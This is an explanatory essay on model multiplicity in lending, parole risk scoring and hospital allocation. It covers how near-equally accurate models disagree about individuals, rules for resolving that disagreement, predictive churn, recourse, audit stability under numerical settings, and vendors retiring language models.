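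Lay people seem to dislike chance in these decisions. Singh and Castillo, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, cite a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues as evidence that the people affected often view randomisation unfavourably. Ganesh and colleagues describe end users as strongly averse to any form of randomisation. This aversion does not prove that lotteries are unfair, and public authorities can defend them for scarce goods such as public housing when applicants are equally needy. But the bank wanted a rule it could justify to the people it rejects, and that is harder to do if they dislike the rule from the start.

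### Sending contested cases to a person

The bank could let its models decide the clear cases and give the contested ones to a loan officer. The system may then let a wrong prediction through unchecked or send a correct one for needless review. Lowering the threshold for review reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a test for contested cases that considers the vote count, how far the models' combined prediction lies from the cut-off, and how much each model's prediction moves when the case changes slightly. They tried it on language models adapted to text and to tables of personal data. Checking with several models let far fewer wrong predictions through than checking with one, but moderately increased the number of reviews.

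Tests of this sort can't catch a mistake that all the models make with confidence. The reviewer may also be as arbitrary as the models, since another loan officer might read the same file differently. A loan officer who sees only the data on which the models disagreed has little to add, so review is most useful when the officer can find out something the models lacked, such as the reason for a missed payment. The admissions officers in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* had essays and recommendation letters to read.

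### Correcting the models until they agree

In 2023, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein proposed treating disagreement as evidence of error. If two models give very different probabilities for a large enough group of people, past outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong about that group. The developer corrects that model and repeats the process.

Suppose two credit models disagree about 200 past borrowers. Model A puts their average risk of default at 30 per cent and model B at 50 per cent, and in fact 46 per cent defaulted. If model A also has the worse Brier score for these borrowers, the method of Haghighat and colleagues shifts its predictions for them by

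shift = λ × (actual rate − A's average) + (1 − λ) × (average of all models − A's average)

where λ sets how much weight the outcomes get compared with the consensus. If λ is 0.5 and the average of all the models is 40 per cent, the shift is 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 points, which moves model A's average to 43 per cent. The algorithm keeps the change only if it improves model A's Brier score for these borrowers. It then applies the same shift to new applicants about whom the two models disagree in the same direction.

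On the four datasets, this left 91 to 99.8 per cent fewer cases in which two models' probabilities differed by more than five points. Accuracy fell slightly on COMPAS and rose on the others. The bank could tell an applicant that it had compared the conflicting predictions with what happened to similar people, which is a better answer than it could give under most of the other rules.

Reconciliation needs large groups. With 200 borrowers, the observed default rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is small enough to reject model A's figure. With 20 borrowers, the standard error is about 11 points, and the data can hardly distinguish the two models. Reconciliation also corrects only averages, so the bank still does not know which 46 per cent of borrowers will default.

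Haghighat and colleagues offer an optional first step that lenders should avoid. It reverses a person's recorded outcome in the training data when that outcome contradicts a confident average prediction. For example, a borrower who repaid when the models expected default would be relabeled as a defaulter. This may correct clerical errors, but such a borrower may also be the best evidence that the models are missing something.

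### The most favourable prediction: a test in Catalan prisons

Under the last rule, the bank approves anyone whom at least one comparable model would approve, so no rejected applicant can complain that another of the bank's models would have approved them. Singh and Castillo tested the equivalent rule for prisoners, which gives each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces.

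Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009. It uses 43 features to estimate whether an inmate will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release, and staff consider its estimate when advising on parole and prison conditions. An outside audit found that it missed many future reoffenders and wrongly flagged nationals and foreigners at different rates. Few releases had reliable outcome labels, because staff had to label them by hand using complicated legal rules. Singh and Castillo turned those rules into a program, which specialists at the Catalan Department of Justice checked and corrected until its labels matched their own. The program labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's training data.

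The researchers trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points. They required that a worse value on any feature could never lower the score, so that progress in rehabilitation could not count against an inmate. Starting from ten such systems, a solver searched for others whose error was at most one percentage point higher and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This produced a pool of 78 models.

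In a test on the 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen models from the pool agreed about a person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the people. The models gave quite different numbers of points to the same features, so they were not near-copies. Most of the people the models disagreed about had scores close to the cut-off.

Accuracy alone would have allowed much more conflict. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is therefore lowest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over everyone, which gives

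lowest possible agreement = 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and δ is the fractional part of μ. If the 78 models were wrong about 35 per cent of people, as the starting models were, agreement could have been as low as 54 per cent. At that error rate, 91 per cent agreement means that two models are both wrong about roughly 31 per cent of people.

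Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped by ruling out models that would have disagreed. That seems to conflict with *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, where fairness methods increased disagreement. The kind of requirement may explain the difference. Fixing the direction of every feature's effect limits how a model can treat each individual, whereas a developer can often close a gap between groups in many ways, each changing different people's predictions.

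The next table compares the lowest-risk rule with three single models on the 2019 releases. A false positive is a person who did not reoffend although the model predicted they would. The last column gives the largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups.

| Method | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 |
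| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 |
| One scoring system (average of the ten starting models) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 |
| Lowest score from the 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 |

RisCanvi's accuracy is misleading. Only 29 per cent of these people reoffended, so a model that always predicted no reoffending would have been right about 71 per cent of the time.

Compared with one scoring system, the lowest-risk rule would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about 77 more reoffenders. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. Anyone who thinks that missing a reoffender is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone should prefer the single model.

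The study also compared the lowest-risk rule with combining the models' predictions, drawing a random model for each person, and taking the highest score. The lowest-risk rule ranked first by balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of correct predictions for people who reoffended and people who did not. But its balanced accuracy of 70.6 per cent was close to the 70.0 for one scoring system and 70.7 for boosted trees, so it mostly exchanged one kind of mistake for the other.

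A higher cut-off for a single model would make a similar trade-off, but the study does not report that comparison. The new models probably predicted too much reoffending in general, because about 55 per cent of the people in their training data had reoffended. That share was high because the later years included only known reoffenders. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this helps explain why the rule did well, and note that any developer would face the same gap in recent data. Some of the benefit may therefore come from lower scores overall rather than from settling conflicts between models.

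The rule can also become more lenient as the pool grows, because each new model can turn a high-risk label into a low-risk one but never the reverse. The effect is moderate with 78 models that mostly agree, but the two million COMPAS trees disagreed about 52 per cent of people, and the rule would label all of those people low-risk. A prison service would have to fix the tolerance and the pool in advance, and those choices would largely determine how lenient the rule is.

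Singh and Castillo's main argument for the rule is legal and moral. Criminal law resolves doubt in favour of the accused, and Spanish law already describes the final report on a prisoner as a "probability judgment". Prisoners rarely see how a score works, so they can hardly discover that another model would have favoured them, and the rule acts as an appeal that succeeds automatically. Each score also comes from one readable model, unlike a score decided by a vote.

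They describe this as settling the doubt to the institution's disadvantage, but victims of later crimes would also bear some of the harm. The argument is strong for punishments and weaker for decisions such as loans, where approving every applicant whom any model would approve could lead to many more defaults, some of which would hurt the borrowers themselves. The study also did not test how staff would use the new scores. That matters in Catalonia, where, according to reports that Singh and Castillo cite, prosecutors have used high RisCanvi scores to oppose parole even after evaluation teams had lowered them.

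### Should institutions agree with one another?

Taking a majority vote of many models can make one lender's decisions more consistent. But if every lender does this with models trained on similar data, they will tend to make the same decisions, and the same people will be rejected everywhere. Black and colleagues therefore propose that each private lender or employer draw its own model at random and then keep it. Each institution would be consistent, but a person rejected by one could still succeed at another.

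Disagreement between scores can be seen as a fault or as a safeguard. When the three American credit bureaus gave many consumers quite different scores, Citron and Pasquale saw evidence of arbitrary assessment. But someone with one bad score might be able to get a loan only because another bureau scored them higher.

Variety can also improve decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each firm on its own. Suppose two firms hire in turn from three candidates, one of whom is unsuitable. A shared algorithm ranks the unsuitable candidate first 10 per cent of the time and second 40 per cent of the time, so one of the firms hires him half the time.

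Now suppose that each firm makes its own independent ranking, which puts him first 12 per cent of the time and second 40 per cent of the time. The firm that chooses first hires him 12 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm ranks him above the remaining suitable candidate, and so hires him, 32 per cent of the time (12 plus half of 40, if neither suitable candidate tends to rank higher than the other). One of the firms therefore hires him only about 40 per cent of the time (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.32). Each ranking is slightly worse than the shared one, but the second firm benefits from an independent opinion.

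Ganesh and colleagues cite evidence that institutions can reject the same people even when their models share only some components. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the first mathematical definition of this sameness of outcomes, based on how often every decision-maker fails the same individual. It adds that some universal rejections are deserved, such as those of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

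If many institutions use language models to make predictions about people, those predictions may become more alike. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four prompt wordings. The results fell between complete uniformity and excessive variation.

The value of using different models depends on how many other chances a person has. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues propose the goal that no set of algorithms should severely limit access to opportunity. That goal is a reason for each lender or employer to use a separate model. A prison service gains nothing from variety, because each prisoner faces only one prison service. A vote among models, or a rule that favours the prisoner, suits it better.

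### When qualified people outnumber places

Drawing different models helps rejected people only if the models choose different people. Jain and colleagues, who include Creel, argue that they often do not when places are scarce. In their ten-person example, the number of ways to pick four of the six qualified people and one of the other four is

C(6, 4) × C(4, 1) = 15 × 4 = 60

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Each qualified person appears in 40 of the 60. Suppose one model selects qualified people A, B, C and D, another selects A, B, C and E, and both add the same unqualified person. Choosing between these models at random gives D and E an even chance, while A, B and C are certain of a place. F is just as qualified and has no chance at all.

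If 100 people, 50 of them qualified, apply for 25 places, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to make a selection that includes 21 qualified people. Jain and colleagues call this range of possible selections allocation multiplicity, and they tested how much of it near-optimal models capture.

The researchers used a partly synthetic version of the American data on patients who might receive extra care. In one set of simulations, a hospital had places for 250 of 1,000 patients. Patients counted as qualified if they had at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year, as 32 per cent did. The researchers produced near-optimal models in four ways, and under each model the places went to the 250 patients it scored highest. About 87 or 88 per cent of those selected were qualified.

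| Source of the selections | Models | Distinct selections | Chance that two selections treat a patient alike | Lowest ratio of illnesses, Black to white patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different subsets of features | 1,674 | 502 | 95% | 1.12 |
| Different training samples | 997 | 997 | 97% | 1.12 |
| Different order of training data | 959 | 75 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Altered network weights | 999 | 54 | 99% | 1.18 |
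| All equally good selections | – | Too many to list | 80% | 0.86 |

A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker on average than the selected white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Every near-optimal model produced this difference, although equally good selections without it existed. Depending on the method, 15 to 30 per cent of qualified patients did not get a place from any model. Averaging the models did not help, and the resulting selections favoured older patients more than a typical equally good selection would.

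Jain and colleagues give three reasons. Developers judge models by their loss on past data, which is different from the number of qualified people who get places. Giving places to the top scorers leaves out everyone just below the cutoff, however small the difference in scores. And if the data understate some people's needs, every model trained on those data will rank those people low.

The comparison is less damaging to the models than it looks, because the hospital could draw evenly from all the equally good selections only if it knew which patients would fall ill. If it knew that, it would fill all 250 places with qualified patients. The full collection of selections can therefore serve only as a benchmark for how much the models miss.

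A hospital could still depart from the strict ranking, for example by giving 200 places to the highest scorers and holding a lottery for the other 50 among the next 150 patients. This would select a few more people who turn out not to need the programme, but it would help qualified patients near the cutoff. To help those whom every model ranks far below the cutoff, the hospital would need new information, which it could get by examining people who have sparse records because they seldom see a doctor.

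## What makes a set of models hard to manage in use?

After a lender chooses one model from its candidate pool, it can delete the others or keep them in reserve. Storing them costs almost nothing, and a reserve is useful if the deployed model fails. Suppose staff notice, a few months after launch, that the model wrongly rejects many recent graduates. Training a new model would take weeks, but another model in the pool may already handle graduates better. Hsu and colleagues call this ability to switch "reactive robustness".

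Replacing a failed model with another from the set helps only if the two disagree about the people affected. On any group of cases, the replacement's error rate can be lower than the failed model's by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. If the deployed model gets 60 per cent of graduates wrong, a replacement that disagrees with it on 10 per cent of them still gets at least half wrong. Hsu and colleagues tested this on decision trees by altering the data so that the best tree made mistakes. The trees whose predictions had differed most from the best tree's on unaltered data tended to stay the most accurate on the altered data.

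The set also goes out of date slowly if few records change. Changing K of n records can put a near-optimal model at most 2K/n further behind the best, by the same argument that limits what the set reveals about one person. If the tolerance is one percentage point and 1,000 of 100,000 records change, the old models are at most three points behind. If 6,000 change, the limit is 13 points, which is too loose to be useful. Hsu and colleagues altered 6 per cent of the records and found that most trees stayed in the set, but they widened the tolerance by 2K/n for that comparison, so a tree could stay in the set and still be well behind the best one.

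Another of their theorems covers changes in who applies. It guarantees that models within one point of the best stay within two points, but only if the change is very small. A rise in the share of self-employed applicants from 50 to 50.5 per cent would reach that limit. The theorem also assumes that people with the same features repay as often as before. A recession would break that assumption, just when a lender is likely to need a replacement model. All the models could also become less accurate together, so the set would stay intact but contain no good model.

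The lender should therefore validate a reserve model on recent applicants before switching to it, including people whom the original fault did not affect. If the two models disagree about 5 per cent of 100,000 applicants a year, the switch changes 5,000 decisions, and most of them may have nothing to do with graduates. The lender should also test the reserve model on cases not already flagged, since it may have done well on the flagged ones by luck.

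### What banks already do

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the current guidance for American banks on managing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the earlier guidance for the banks that the OCC supervises.

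The new text is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need it sooner, they should consider safeguards such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A lender that has to replace a failing model overnight could rely on this exception, but validating one or two reserve models in advance would be safer.

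Many banks also run a "challenger" model beside the one in use, which they call the champion. The challenger scores the same applicants, but the bank acts only on the champion's scores. The guidance mentions benchmarking against other models as a way to assess a model's design, and describes keeping an inventory of models "under development or in use" as common practice. It does not mention challenger models by name.

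A challenger model resembles one member of a candidate pool, but banks usually want to know whether it is better overall than the champion, the model already in use. To manage a set, they would also have to record which applicants the two models disagree about. They could later check only the disagreements where the champion approved the applicant, because a bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

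A large pool would strain this system. Scoring each applicant with 100 small models takes little computation, but validating the models takes expert time, and monitoring them produces false alarms. If a monthly check wrongly flags a sound model 1 per cent of the time, a bank that monitors 100 models can expect about one false alarm a month. The guidance lets banks match their effort to a model's importance, so a bank could fully validate a few reserve models that differ from the champion and only keep records of the rest.

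It also asks banks to consider risks that several models share because they rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. This matters for backup models because, if all of them were trained on the same flawed dataset, there may be no good replacement among them, however many there are.

### Predictions that flip when the model changes

Even a routine model update reverses some predictions. Predictive churn is the share of people whose prediction changes between the old model and the new one. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent. Churn can be as low as 1 per cent, if the new model makes no new mistakes, or as high as 19 per cent, if the two models have no mistakes in common.

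Some of these flips are welcome because they correct mistakes, which, as *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) points out, is the purpose of an update. If churn is 5 per cent in the example, then 3 per cent of people go from a wrong prediction to a right one, and 2 per cent go from right to wrong. Among 100,000 applicants, the new model misjudges 2,000 people whom the old model judged correctly, even though the new model is more accurate overall.

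Watson-Daniels and colleagues asked whether a lender could identify, before updating a model, the people whose predictions were likely to flip. They trained neural networks on part of a dataset, retrained them on all of it and counted the predictions that flipped. The first training set contained 95 per cent of the data for the small update and 50 per cent for the large one. Before each update, they also trained a pool of near-optimal networks and flagged everyone for whom the networks' predictions differed.

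| Data | Flipped, small update | Of these, flagged in advance | Flipped, large update | Of these, flagged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgage applications | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

Disagreement among the models in the pool helped identify people whose predictions would change. On the credit data, it flagged about 5.3 per cent of people. The figures imply that predictions flipped in the large update for roughly 44 per cent of those flagged, compared with about 3 per cent of everyone else. But more than half of the flips were among people for whom all the models had given the same prediction. A lender could therefore warn flagged applicants that their results may change, but could not promise other applicants that theirs will stay the same.

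The lender cannot reduce churn simply by starting from a different random seed. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that all models from the same random training procedure have the same expected churn. The lender can combine many models, which makes predictions steadier but multiplies the computation needed to train and run them. It can also train the new model to imitate the old one, but too much imitation stops the new model from learning from new data.

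The lender could also choose its update from a pool of candidate models by counting how many correct predictions each would turn into wrong ones. Keeping predictions stable conflicts with some other uses of the pool. For example, Hsu and colleagues suggest rotating between models so that attackers cannot exploit one model's weaknesses, but each rotation would change some people's results for reasons unrelated to their applications.

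### Advice that the new model does not honour

Lenders can tell rejected applicants how to qualify, for example by raising their credit score by 50 points. Researchers call such advice algorithmic recourse. An applicant may need months to follow it, and by then the lender may have a new model that still rejects her.

Most research on this problem looks for safer advice, which a larger share of possible future models would accept. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) shows that safer advice steers applicants towards profiles that are already common among people with good outcomes, and those profiles usually reflect the majority group. The researchers measured each group's burden as the average effort the advice required multiplied by the group's rejection rate. In most of their tests, methods whose advice survived more updates also produced larger differences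 in burden between groups.

How well safer advice protects applicants depends on how the model is updated. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six methods for producing such advice under eight kinds of model change, and the best method varied with the kind of change.

Ganesh and colleagues want the lender to share the burden by training several candidate updates and deploying the one that honours the most advice. Suppose an applicant has done what the lender asked, and a share p of near-optimal models would now approve her. The chance that at least one of k randomly drawn models approves her is

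1 − (1 − p)^k

If each model independently has a 50 per cent chance of approving an applicant, the chance that at least one approves her rises from 50 per cent with one model to 97 per cent with five.

However, the lender has to use the same model for everyone. Suppose 20 applicants have followed the advice they were given and been promised approval, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of approval from a random model. The chance that a given model approves all 20 is only about 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten models does so is 11 per cent.

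The researchers therefore also tested the rule on groups of applicants, using 39 datasets and pools of models trained on resampled data. Choosing the best of 10 models kept more advice valid than picking one at random, and choosing from 100 kept even more valid, without making the advice more demanding. The gain was largest where about half of the advice would have stayed valid anyway. Some advice still failed under the best model, so the lender had to decide which applicants' promises to break. The rule helps applicants only at the lender that adopts it, whereas safer advice may improve their chances elsewhere too.

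More simply, a lender that keeps its old models could let the model that produced the advice decide any new application from the same person within, say, six months. The lender would then keep every promise to applicants who followed the advice exactly, but a slightly outdated model would make some of its decisions. This would be a bad idea if the lender had replaced the old model because it was faulty.

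The same update is also unlikely to have the smallest gap between groups, the fewest harmful flips and the most honoured advice. The lender should rank these aims before it sees the candidate updates. Otherwise, it can justify almost any choice afterwards.

### Judging a decision by the model that made it

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant in March, updates its model in June and receives her complaint in October. Scoring her again with the October model would not explain the rejection. A conflict ratio from the October pool would not explain it either, because models trained on newer data might agree about her even if the March models disagreed.

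The lender therefore needs a record of the data as the model received them, the score, the cut-off and the model version. If it combined several models, it also needs each model's prediction and the rule that turned them into a decision, including any random draw. To show how comparable models would have treated her in March, it must also keep that month's pool and its tolerance.

The right version of the model can still give a different answer on different equipment. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and faster settings round them more coarsely. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, measured how this affects fairness audits by changing the numerical settings while keeping the models, records and cut-offs fixed. In one test, a small language model made 204,204 yes-or-no decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The table gives results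 from one type of Nvidia processor, compared with very precise 64-bit arithmetic.

| Numerical setting | Decisions changed | Processor hours per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic | 0 | 12.2 |
| TF32 (32-bit numbers, rounded more coarsely before multiplication) | 41 | 2.8 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 586 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 3,654 | 3.6 |

The last two rows also involve other software changes, so rounding alone may not explain them. Strict arithmetic took more than four times as long as TF32 in the table, so a deployer might accept some changed decisions to save time. Which people were affected also depended on the processor. On a second Nvidia processor, TF32 changed 39 decisions, and only about 22 of them were among the 41 that changed on the first.

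Audit results were much more stable than individual decisions. No setting changed a result under the four-fifths rule. When Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic, none of their main pass-or-fail results changed. The settings that firms use to cut the cost of running models did change some pass-or-fail results, but in the main tests this happened only where the sample was too small to settle the result.

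In one of these cases, a larger language model was given a test that allowed a gap of five percentage points between men and women. It failed with strict arithmetic, where the gap was 5.7 points, but passed with 8-bit settings, where the gap was 4.2. The 8-bit version also selected 54 per cent of people instead of 45. When Zhang and Chu made it select the same number as the strict version, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed. A firm could exploit this by choosing settings under which its model passes. Zhang and Chu therefore want the auditor to list the permitted settings in advance and report the range of results across them.

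This is a minor problem for most lenders. Changing only the arithmetic did not alter any decisions made with logistic regressions or boosted trees, and retraining a small neural network with a new seed changed 6 of its 60 audit results. Lenders can also store the original score in case a decision is contested, which is much cheaper than preserving the exact hardware and software that produced it.

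### When the deployer cannot retrain the model

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank that buys a scoring model may not receive its code or training data. The bank should still validate the model and monitor its results, but without the code and data it cannot retrain the model to find alternatives. Unless the seller supplies other versions, the bank has to build its set of models from different sellers' products. It can test them on the same past applicants and keep those with similar accuracy.

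Institutions that train a model together have slightly more control. In federated training, several hospitals train on their own patient data and send the results to a central server, which combines them into one model without seeing the data. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* gives three ways to decide whether such a model is near-optimal: by its average performance, by whether it is good enough at a chosen share of the hospitals, or separately for each hospital. Suppose there are three hospitals of equal size, and a model matches the best one at two of them but is three points worse at the third. On average it is one point worse, so it passes a one-point tolerance, but the third hospital should probably use another model.

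A firm that uses language models over the internet can choose among vendors, versions and prompts. Three vendors with two versions each and four prompt wordings give 24 candidates, which the firm can test on cases with known outcomes. It pays usage fees for this instead of training costs. The formal definition fits these candidates poorly because they don't share a model class, but the looser definition in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, which compares models only by their performance, still applies.

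The vendors also control how long the candidate models stay available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their makers had retired two, and the hosting company used for the audit had withdrawn a third. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027.

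Given identical prompts, GPT-4.1's overall pattern of responses to founders' gender, origin and university had changed since the first audit by more than chance would explain. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more than others in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026, though that drop could be due to chance on the stricter of two tests. Facchini could not determine what had changed in the system called GPT-4.1, partly because the 2025 records did not include the version that the provider reported for each answer.

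New York's hiring law lets employers rely on a bias audit for a year. The notice periods that Facchini found are all shorter.

| Company | Stated notice before retiring a model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash; requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash go to version 3.8 since October 2026 |
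| Together AI (host of DeepSeek's model) | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still available |

These periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of their standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

A model needs its own audit even if it replaces one from the same company. DeepSeek's earlier model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the gap was 33 points for its successor. Among funded founders, however, the difference in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an audit of the amounts alone would have found an improvement.

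Switching to another vendor would not have removed the preference for founders from elite universities either. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models from five companies on six pitches, and these founders did better in 35 of the 36 model-pitch combinations. The advantage varied about fourfold between models, so the choice of vendor still mattered. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, since investors may have good reasons to value such degrees. But models from different companies can share a fault if they learned from similar data.

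Changing the prompt is easier than changing the vendor, but the effects of a new prompt are hard to predict. Facchini cites a 2026 study that found that telling a model to ignore discrimination-related content could widen a racial gap. A firm should therefore treat each new prompt as a new model and test it before use.

Facchini wants firms to repeat an audit whenever the provider changes the model, and wants providers to announce changes and name the exact version in every response. Announcements would make the timing of audits less arbitrary, but they would not cover changes that a provider fails to notice or disclose. A firm can check for those by running a fixed set of test cases every week and comparing the answers with earlier ones. It should first measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, because Facchini found that one model's preference for elite universities shifted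 noticeably within a single test run.

Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a group. This could show that a preference persists, but a firm would still need a current test to know how large it is. Firms that need a stable pool can instead download open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained weights, and run them on their own computers. Nobody else can then retire or alter the models, but the firm must choose the numerical settings and maintain the equipment itself.
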